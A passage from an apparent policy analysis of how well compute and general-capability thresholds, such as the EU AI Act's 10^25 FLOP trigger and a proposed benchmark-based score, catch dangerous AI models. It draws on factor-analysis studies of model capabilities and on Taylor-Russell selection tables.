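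about twice as high. But if one of the other steps, such as practical laboratory work, has only a 0.001 chance of success, the same tool raises the total from about 0.0016% to 0.0032%. The risk doubles in both cases, but in the second it stays very small. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard the remaining steps are, and about how many people attempt them. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective judgements from ESM3's documentation, without any measurements.

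They also based the ratings on the open version without considering what its developers had removed from the training data. Hayes describes how the company, EvolutionaryScale, left out data related to viruses and to a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It then tested how well the model's predictions matched published measurements of mutations in viral proteins. With the data removed, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17, roughly what a simple method achieves with no knowledge of the protein family. For other proteins it hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. The filtering had a smaller effect on another viral task, and other people can modify an open model, so nobody can be sure that the protection will last. Still, EvolutionaryScale had no legal duty to filter the data. It also consulted outside experts, who agreed unanimously that the benefits of release greatly outweighed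 the risks, though the company had chosen them itself.

Even if the EU's duties applied, some would not suit a biological tool. Evaluators often test a chatbot by trying to elicit dangerous advice. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warned in 2024 that the equivalent test for a biological tool could mean designing a new virus and measuring how harmful it is, which would be too dangerous and too expensive. The test with published measurements is safer because it creates no new knowledge about harmful viruses. Regulators who want to cover specialist models therefore need different duties as well as a different trigger.

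### General models that need less compute

Hooker used leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores, to show that size is a poor guide to ability. For example, Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon 180B, a large open model released a year earlier, in 2023, even though it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. That comparison exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because developers trained the smaller model on far more text. From the published figures, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23. Llama therefore still did better with about a fifth of the compute, and developers have since found more ways to get the same ability from less training compute.

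Better algorithms are the simplest case. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 10^25 in two years. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind noted in 2025 that if this were the only change, regulators could handle it by updating their thresholds. But a single threshold cannot serve for long both to cover known dangers and to find new ones, because regulators must lower it as a known dangerous ability takes less compute, and raise it with the largest training runs to search for new hazards.

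The compute behind distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early student, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. Current rules typically count only the student's training, although much of what the student learns depends on the teacher's compute. Synthetic data, which the AI Act counts and the US order did not, made up about a quarter of the compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4.

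Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward good results, can make a model much more capable with little compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, probably its base model. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's first training run.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows what this means for the EU threshold. Epoch AI reports that its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement learning that took a fifth of the compute of the original training run. That run used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's published figures, so the total was about

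1.2 × 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 operations,

less than half the threshold. DeepSeek released R1, a more polished version, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed o1. A company that gave someone else's model the same extra training would usually not even count as its provider, because the European Commission sets the limit for modifications at a third of the original compute.

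This gap may partly close by itself. In 2025, the compute used for reinforcement learning was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, far faster than the compute for initial training. As long as the EU counts both, models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning will eventually pass 10^25 too.

The EU's figure does not include computation at the time of use. A model can spend more of it by reasoning for longer or by trying many answers and choosing the best. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in this computation often improves performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. As a rule of thumb, he multiplies the number of tenfold increases by 0.7. For a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation, the exponent becomes

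24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8,

so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations.

But many of the techniques reach a plateau where more computation no longer helps, although developers were quickly raising that plateau when Ord wrote. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The user also pays for every attempt. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but an attacker might for a handful of important ones.

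Ord considers two repairs. Regulators could count the computation used when a model runs, but the rule would then depend on what each user does with the model, whereas current thresholds apply to the model itself. They could instead set a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained in a way that lets them benefit from long reasoning. He thinks this might save compute thresholds but would make them more complicated and less clear. Tools cause a similar difficulty because they add ability without extra training.

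Developers could also deliberately exploit gaps like these to keep a model outside the rules.

### How long the leaders stay ahead

Methods that need less compute are a serious problem for a trigger meant to control a known danger, because the danger soon spreads to models below the threshold. They matter less for finding an unlisted hazard, because coverage, c, depends on where the hazard first appears. The companies with the most compute can also use better algorithms, reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so they usually reach a new level of ability first. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect new capabilities to keep appearing first in the models that use the most compute, despite the weaknesses they describe. A distilled model gets much of its ability from a larger teacher model, so a hazard in the distilled model has probably already appeared in the teacher.

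Exceptions are possible. A small company might discover a new training method, or users might find a new capability in a small model by running it for far longer than anyone had tried. R1-Zero is not a clear example of either, since OpenAI had already shown what reasoning models could do.

Cheaper methods reduce the time available to act. CEPS (2026), a policy institute in Brussels, refers to a six-month window between a frontier capability and its open-source equivalent. If the duties on leading developers reveal a hazard after two months, regulators and defenders have about four months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A warning after eight months comes too late to prevent the spread. A shorter window therefore lowers L, the loss that timely detection averts, even when coverage is high.

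Some open models exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The EU's open-source exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models, so CEPS thinks the legal text already mostly covers them. Enforcement is difficult because once people around the world have copied a model, they no longer need its developer to use it.

A relative definition accounts for gains in training efficiency better than a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. An open model six months behind would count, however little compute it took to train. ESM3 would not, because the definition covers only general-purpose systems.

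### Small models and unlisted hazards

A regulator can cover the best-known dangers from specialist models and still keep a general trigger, though critics often cite these models as a reason to abandon it. Those dangers are biological and chemical, and most domain lists already include both. The regulator can add such a list, with its own tests or thresholds, while the general trigger continues to cover large models.

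| | Hazard on a domain list | Unlisted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Model above the general trigger | Both methods cover it | Only the general trigger covers it |
| Model below the general trigger | Only the list covers it | Neither covers it |

A small model with an unlisted hazard escapes both methods. The drug-discovery model was nearly such a case in 2022. Chemical weapons were a familiar danger, but the AI companies' lists did not yet exist, and the researchers said they had never thought of this kind of misuse. They discovered the problem because the organisers of a Swiss conference asked them to consider how someone could misuse their work. A regulator could ask developers of specialist models the same question at little cost, without first deciding which models are dangerous.

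It is not known how many unlisted hazards begin in small models. The coverage of 0.7 in the earlier invented example implies that three in ten do. If a severe unlisted hazard has a 0.05 chance of appearing each year, the chance of one appearing below the trigger is

0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015,

or about once in 67 years. This is a real gap, but it isn't enough to make the trigger worthless. A trigger that caught 30 models at $1 million each broke even at a coverage of 0.3, so on those figures, the objection would succeed only if more than seven in ten unlisted hazards first appeared in models below the threshold. The known specialist cases do not show that, because nearly all of them concern listed dangers.

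Anderljung and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that dangerous narrow models need their own targeted laws. This approach is reasonable if those laws are written, but so far there are few. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that highly capable biological models are completely unregulated under the EU's new AI rules, although they could pose far greater biosecurity risks than the models the rules cover. The EU's proposed Biotech Act could include duties for such models, but Qureshi and colleagues say it is at an early stage.

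The position in the United States and Britain seems no better. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a short study from a research hackathon, compared 14 US and four UK instruments with what protein-design tools can do. It found fragmented rules and no equivalent replacement for the biosecurity provisions of the revoked US order. Most of the instruments apply only after a model has produced a design, for example when a customer orders genetic material from a company that screens its orders.

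## Whether AI capability is one quantity or several

The coverage of 0.7 in the earlier example was invented. The real value depends largely on how closely dangerous abilities follow overall capability. One overall score can stand for untested abilities if models that are good at mathematics and programming are nearly always good at everything else, but not if abilities vary independently. Researchers study this by measuring how closely many models' scores on many tests rise and fall together.

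### How one number can summarise many tests

Suppose researchers give a large group of models four tests, in mathematics, programming, biology and law. They rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from one model to another, which is called the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while having no correlation with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests.

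The more closely the tests agree, the more of the total variation the first component accounts for. If every pair among k tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component is simply the average score, and its share of the variation is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4, or 85%, of the variance. At a correlation of 0.5, it accounts for about 63%. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would still account for 25%, so the share means little without the number of tests.

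Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the test scores. It separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test, which includes measurement error. If every test depends strongly on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor. Some studies report the percentage of all variation that a factor explains, and others report the percentage of only the shared variation, so their figures are not directly comparable.

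Researchers must also decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a strict method, keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size, while looser rules keep more.

### Early studies of language models

Psychologists have long used these methods on people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Most studies of language models have found that it accounts for a larger share of the variation in their scores.

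In one of the first studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The sample was small, and the three factors fitted the data poorly, as Kearns notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

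A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor (correlation about 0.6). Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

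Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal components to predict how well models would do on new tasks. Three components, corresponding roughly to general knowledge, reasoning and programming, accounted for about 97% of the variation, according to *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The resulting measure of capability rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The 97% figure combines all three components and does not show the first one's share. When Kearns applied the same method to 4,395 models, the first component accounted for at least 73% of the variation.

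### Studies since 2025

Newer studies have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor, whereas *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found several. Kearns used by far the largest sample, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested some of the newest models.

| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
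|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% of the variation |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of the variation |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the common variation |
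| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component with 90% of the variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One factor; the first component has 79% of the variation |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The study that found eight factors used looser rules than parallel analysis, and its 44 tests could reveal abilities that a smaller set would miss. Two of the studies that found a single factor, Zhu's and the neuropsychological one, took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they do not independently confirm each other.

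#### Size and release date

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In his data, parameter count explained almost half of the variation in the largest factor. He then built a statistical model that included size explicitly and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows. In that model, no single factor dominated. Two factors explained 41% and 36% of the common variation, and a third explained 14%. The three correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgements such as recognising sarcasm, and reasoning in several steps.

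However, including size does not seem to have split the factor, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same three shares. Whether one factor dominates these data therefore depends on how the researcher scales the scores. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to about 92%. Kearns's three main factors all grow with size, so a larger model tends to be ahead on each. A factor that mostly reflects size may be a poor measure of intelligence, but a compute trigger depends on such a factor.

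Developers rarely publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every test for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was small and the real effect of the adjustment could be zero.

Zhu also left out one test at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from their other results. An unlisted hazard is similar, because no test for it contributes to the overall score. For four tests of professional work and tool use, the average of the other results accounted for 77% of the variation in scores. Using three factors raised this to 81%, though the single average did better with another family of prediction methods. The remaining tests always included some similar to the one left out, so an entirely new kind of ability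 would probably be harder to predict.

#### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer used four tests to look for changes over time. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven released in the following six months, and 64% among four released after that, when reasoning models began to appear. He interprets the decline as growing specialisation. But the last group has only four models, so a single unusual one could produce this result, and the share was still above 90% when he pooled all periods.

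Krakauer also removed the first component from a set of five tests and examined what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of specialisation. But the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The five tests had almost equal weights, so the remainders for each model must nearly cancel out. If they vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about

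−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25.

The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Hard mathematics and hard science questions were still correlated (0.59), as were simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks (0.53).

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a much more varied set of tests, the first component accounted for only about half of the variation. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, so this component probably reflects the company's priorities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on one scale but acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe them, since one model may be better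 at coding and another at interpreting images.

Creativity may be another partly separate ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' creativity scores across six domains. After the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the factor still accounted for 76.8%. If their measure of reasoning was imperfect, though, the adjusted scores would still partly reflect general capability.

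### A single score proposed for the EU

The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities requires a comparison with the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose basing that comparison on a score built from the first principal component. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published their proposal in October 2025 as an external study that does not represent the Commission's position.

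They recommend six public benchmarks and demonstrate the method on four of them, with 33 models. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, GPQA Diamond asks very hard science questions, MATH Level 5 contains difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. They rescale the results and calculate the first component, which gives a weight for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Weight |
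|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

To score a model, a developer writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. The four weights are nearly equal on the common scale, so a simple average would rank the models similarly. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest it as an easier alternative.

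A regulator would have to set the cut-off itself, by choosing a reference model that it considers just capable enough to include and using that model's score. The example uses GPT-4o, which gives a cut-off of 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues call this choice arbitrary and think that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

A tiered procedure spares weaker models most of the tests:

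1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% does not count as having high-impact capabilities.
2. The remaining models take GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Those that score below 40% and 45% respectively also drop out.
3. The rest take the remaining benchmarks, and the developer calculates the overall score.

The percentages are only illustrations. Every six months, the regulator would replace outdated benchmarks and update the threshold, the set of models and the testing instructions.

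#### How reliable the score is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the ranking of models depends on the choice of benchmarks. When they left out any one of the four benchmarks, about 96% of model pairs stayed in the same order. When they left out two, between 90% and 94% did. This suggests that the four benchmarks are largely interchangeable. But all four measure answers to short, self-contained questions, so the result does not show that the ranking would hold for biological laboratory work or a long cyberattack.

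The data also contain obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom because it kept reaching its output limit before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much weaker model, apparently scored 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept with many known failures. The first three components in the example accounted for 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation, and the faulty scores may be one reason the first component's share was not larger.

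They also admit more fundamental limits. Nobody has fully established what the components mean, and the results can change with the choice of models and tests. The benchmarks also have to cover the abilities that matter. For example, they write that coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities. The method therefore measures how close a model is to the most advanced general models, and was not designed to detect particular dangers.

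#### Benchmarks that have lost their value

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by May 2025 the best models might already be scoring too close to the maximum on HumanEval for the benchmark to distinguish them, and that MMLU-Pro might be nearly saturated too. In their data, o3-mini had scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH Level 5. Scores on GPQA Diamond had more room to rise then, but a curve Krakauer fitted to the best results up to the end of 2025 levels off at about 92%.

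The fifth recommended benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) also rates it as flawed. The proposal's final benchmark, a shortened version of MLE-bench, tests machine-learning engineering. At least half of the six benchmarks were therefore poor at separating leading models within a year of publication, which supports frequent updates.

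### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous skill

General benchmarks don't directly show whether dangerous abilities follow the same pattern. The most direct comparison is still *Safetywashing* (2024), which used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Across the models tested, this knowledge increased sharply with overall capability. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on a similar scale.

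The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives model scores from 58.6% to 78.2% on the 408 chemistry questions, where guessing would score 25%. With that many questions, each score has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the gap between the top and bottom models is real, but the top three, all between 77% and 78.2%, were effectively tied. This spread alone does not show whether hazardous knowledge follows overall capability.

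Knowledge is also only part of what an attacker needs. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) notes that WMDP mainly measures models' knowledge, not their ability to carry out a procedure. Knowledge can grow without a matching gain in practical ability, even within one domain. Amazon found that its Nova Premier model had more theoretical knowledge of cybersecurity than the earlier Nova Pro but posed no greater risk in practical hacking exercises, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly warns that results on written tests may not predict success in a laboratory.

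A developer can also deliberately weaken the link between hazardous knowledge and general capability, which rise together under ordinary training. The same paper describes a training method that made models worse at WMDP while largely preserving their general abilities. The reverse should also be possible, with specialised data adding dangerous knowledge to an otherwise unremarkable model.

Different dangerous domains can also advance at different times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares them with specialists who have a doctorate or equivalent experience. The specialists scored 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry ones. AISI reports that the best models have far surpassed specialists in biology, while chemistry is catching up fast, a difference that an overall score would not show.

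### The cyber divergence of 2026

In 2026 AISI's measure of cyber ability rose faster than expected, while Epoch AI's overall index kept to its usual pace. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI calculated in November 2025 that this time was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

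Meanwhile, the highest score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That is close to the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports since September 2024. At 14 points a year and one cyber doubling every 4.7 months, the index rose about 5.5 points per doubling. If that ratio had stayed fixed, cyber ability could not have departed from its trend while the index stayed on its own trend.

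The size of the divergence is uncertain. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them, so both models were at the limit of what the tests could measure. AISI does not know whether the two models represent an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The two sets of results being compared also cover different models and months.

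Other evidence supports fast growth in cyber ability, though not necessarily a sudden break. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used a similar method with ten security professionals and found that AI's offensive cyber ability has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

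The change may also reflect progress in long independent work more than in cyber. Using METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. An index that combines many tests, most of them short, could miss part of such a change. Even cyber ability isn't a single quantity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

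The divergence shows that a given increase in the overall index can come with a larger increase in a particular danger than past experience suggests. It does not show that a model with weaker general capabilities can overtake the leading models at cyberattacks, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both among the most advanced models of their time.

### Why a strong general factor can mislead

Samples that mix very weak and very strong models exaggerate how closely abilities go together. Suppose that among models of the same generation, scores on two tests have a correlation of only 0.3 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points. Each new generation does better on both tests, and the averages of the generations have a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation across all the models is then

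(0.3 × 10² + 20²) / (10² + 20²) = 430 / 500 = 0.86.

Someone who sees only the 0.86 would greatly overestimate how well one test predicts the other among current models. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that wide ranges of release dates tend to raise such figures. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

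Models from the same period also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to a single underlying ability. Krakauer notes that developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and try to improve them on the same well-known benchmarks. If every company works on both mathematics and programming, scores in both will rise together, even if progress in one contributes nothing to the other.

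The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect, because researchers and companies favour tests that are popular, easy to score and suitable for language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong general factor it found partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set. A factor analysis cannot reveal an ability that none of its tests measure, which is a particular weakness when the aim is to learn about unlisted hazards.

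Researchers leave specialist models out of these samples because a protein model such as ESM3, for example, cannot answer law questions or write a program. This removes the clearest examples of high ability in one domain and almost none elsewhere. The correlations therefore describe general-purpose language models and give no reason to expect a general score to identify dangerous specialist ones.

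Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at many tasks because developers work on each one. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world. It sees developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though such training may also improve other abilities.

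The difference matters for hazards that nobody has listed. In a deep world, an untested dangerous ability would rise with the overall score, and the most capable models would usually have it first. In a contingent world, the ability would be more likely to appear wherever a developer had trained for a related useful skill, so a company whose model was modest overall could produce it before the leading developers did.

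## What a trigger catches when capability has several dimensions

If models can excel in one domain and be ordinary in the rest, a general-capability trigger will miss some of those that do. How many it misses depends on how the trigger combines different abilities and how closely the hazard correlates with those abilities.

### A specialist below the cut-off

The score Hobbhahn and colleagues propose for the EU is a weighted sum of four benchmark results, minus 5.25. Their example uses GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as the cut-off. Here are two invented models, a generalist and a coding specialist.

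| | Weight | Generalist | Coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 2.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.27 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| MATH Level 5 (mathematics) | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum less 5.25 | | 1.27 | 0.49 |

The trigger catches the generalist but misses the specialist, even though the specialist is better at programming. The specialist's lead in programming raises its score by about 0.20, but its weaker results on the other three benchmarks lower it by 0.98. Even a perfect programming result would raise its score only to 0.58. Under the tiered procedure, it would never take the programming test, because testing ends at the first step for any model below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

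The same thing happens with real models. In the data that Hobbhahn and colleagues collected, GPT-4o mini solved 87.8% of the programming tasks and Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 82.3%. But GPT-4o mini's overall score was 0.80 and Gemini 1.5 Flash's was 1.34, so the cut-off catches only Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weaker of the two at programming.

Any weighted sum that gives substantial weight to several abilities allows this, because weakness in one can cancel strength in another. Changing the weights does not easily fix the problem. GPT-4o also programs well, so a heavier weight on programming raises the cut-off along with the specialist's score. The weight would have to rise from 1.98 to about 12 for the specialist's score to match GPT-4o's. At that weight, the formula would mostly measure programming and would miss specialists in other abilities.

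### How coverage depends on correlation

A single missed specialist is little evidence of how often such misses happen. To estimate that, suppose general capability and some hazardous ability both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the models released in a year. The trigger applies to the 10% of models with the most general capability, and the dangerous models are the 10% with the most of the hazardous ability. If the hazard is equally likely to appear first in any dangerous model, coverage, c, is the share of dangerous models above the trigger.

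Personnel psychologists solved this problem long ago. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, calculated how many of the people a company hires with the help of a test will turn out to be satisfactory. Their tables give the share of selected people who are satisfactory, which corresponds to the share of caught models that are dangerous. To get coverage from it, multiply by the fraction of models that the trigger catches and divide by the fraction that are dangerous. At a correlation of 0.5, for instance, 26% of the models above a top-20% trigger are dangerous, so

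c = 0.26 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.52.

| Correlation between general capability and hazard | Trigger takes top 10%; top 10% dangerous | Trigger takes top 20%; top 10% dangerous | Trigger takes top 10%; top 5% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 52% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 70% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 92% | 86% |

At a correlation of zero, a top-10% trigger does no better than picking one model in ten at random. Even at 0.9, it misses almost a third of the dangerous models. But a moderate correlation is more useful than it sounds, which was Taylor and Russell's main point. If half of all applicants are satisfactory and a company hires only the top tenth on a test with a correlation of 0.5, 84% of the people it hires will be satisfactory. Employers of their day dismissed such a test as only 13% as good as a perfect one. At the same correlation,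 the trigger catches about three times as many dangerous models as random selection would.

In the earlier invented example, each tenth of coverage was worth $10 million a year. If developers release 300 models a year and the duties cost $1 million for each, a top-10% trigger costs $30 million a year. Its coverage is worth $10 million at a correlation of 0, $32 million at 0.5 and $69 million at 0.9, so it breaks even at a correlation a little under 0.5. The 0.7 coverage in that example therefore required a correlation of about 0.9, which is generous.

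Lowering the trigger does not make up for a weak correlation. Covering the top 20% of models costs another $30 million but adds less than $25 million in benefits at every correlation in the table. The extra models would be worth covering only if the duties were cheaper.

Coverage is better when the hazard is rarer, as the last column shows. If a model is y standard deviations above average on the hazardous ability, its general capability is on average r × y standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The trigger covers the top 10% of models, which begins at 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With r at 0.5, a model has a 37% chance of being above the trigger if it is 2 standard deviations above average on the hazardous ability, and a 60% chance if it is 3 above. The first model to show a new danger is probably extreme in the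 hazardous ability, so the middle columns may understate coverage.

These calculations assume that capabilities are normally distributed. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, the guide to the statistical package personnelSelectionUtility, advises users to treat normality as an assumption, not a fact. The assumption is doubtful for AI because specialist models, such as those for protein design, form a separate group, and no single correlation describes both them and chatbots.

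Coverage also depends on which correlation is used. In the earlier illustration, the correlation was 0.3 among models of the same generation and 0.86 across all generations, which implies coverage of 22% and about 63% respectively. On these numbers, the trigger would lose money at the lower coverage and return twice its cost at the higher.

### Treating a listed danger as unlisted

Nobody can measure how a hazard correlates with general capability before anyone has identified it. But researchers could take a danger that is already on the lists, pretend that it isn't, and ask whether a general trigger would have caught it:

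1. Choose a listed domain, such as cyberattack, and remove every test related to it from the general score.
2. Set the trigger on the remaining score, using only the models available at the time.
3. Find the first model that reached a dangerous level in the chosen domain, and check whether it was above the trigger.
4. Do the same for every other listed domain.

No published study seems to have measured how well a general-capability trigger would catch models with the dangerous capabilities on developers' lists. *Safetywashing* comes closest. It compared 26 chat models' hazardous knowledge with a score built from twelve general benchmarks, and found rank correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.81 for chemistry. Training compute worked about as well as the score in that sample, with correlations of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.83. If general capability and hazardous knowledge jointly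 follow a bell curve, correlations like these mean that a trigger covering the top 10% of models would catch between 55% and 70% of those with the most hazardous knowledge.

These figures are encouraging, but the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range inflates correlations. The separation was also incomplete because one of the twelve benchmarks, MMLU, includes questions on virology and computer security.

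The scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues published for 33 models on four benchmarks allow a small version of the same exercise with ordinary abilities. Each trial treats one benchmark as unlisted and assumes that the trigger covers the ten models with the highest weighted sum of scores on the other three. Ten models chosen at random would include, on average, about three of the ten best on the unlisted benchmark.

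| Benchmark treated as unlisted | How many of its ten best models the other three benchmarks catch |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 |
| MATH Level 5 | 9 |
| HumanEval | 8 |

The best model on the benchmark left out was always in the top three on the others. In mathematics, the trigger missed only Llama 2 7B, whose result there is almost certainly an error. In programming, it missed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both smaller models from leading companies. Catching eight in ten with a trigger this wide corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. However, an unlisted hazard might have much less in common with these four benchmarks than they have with each other.

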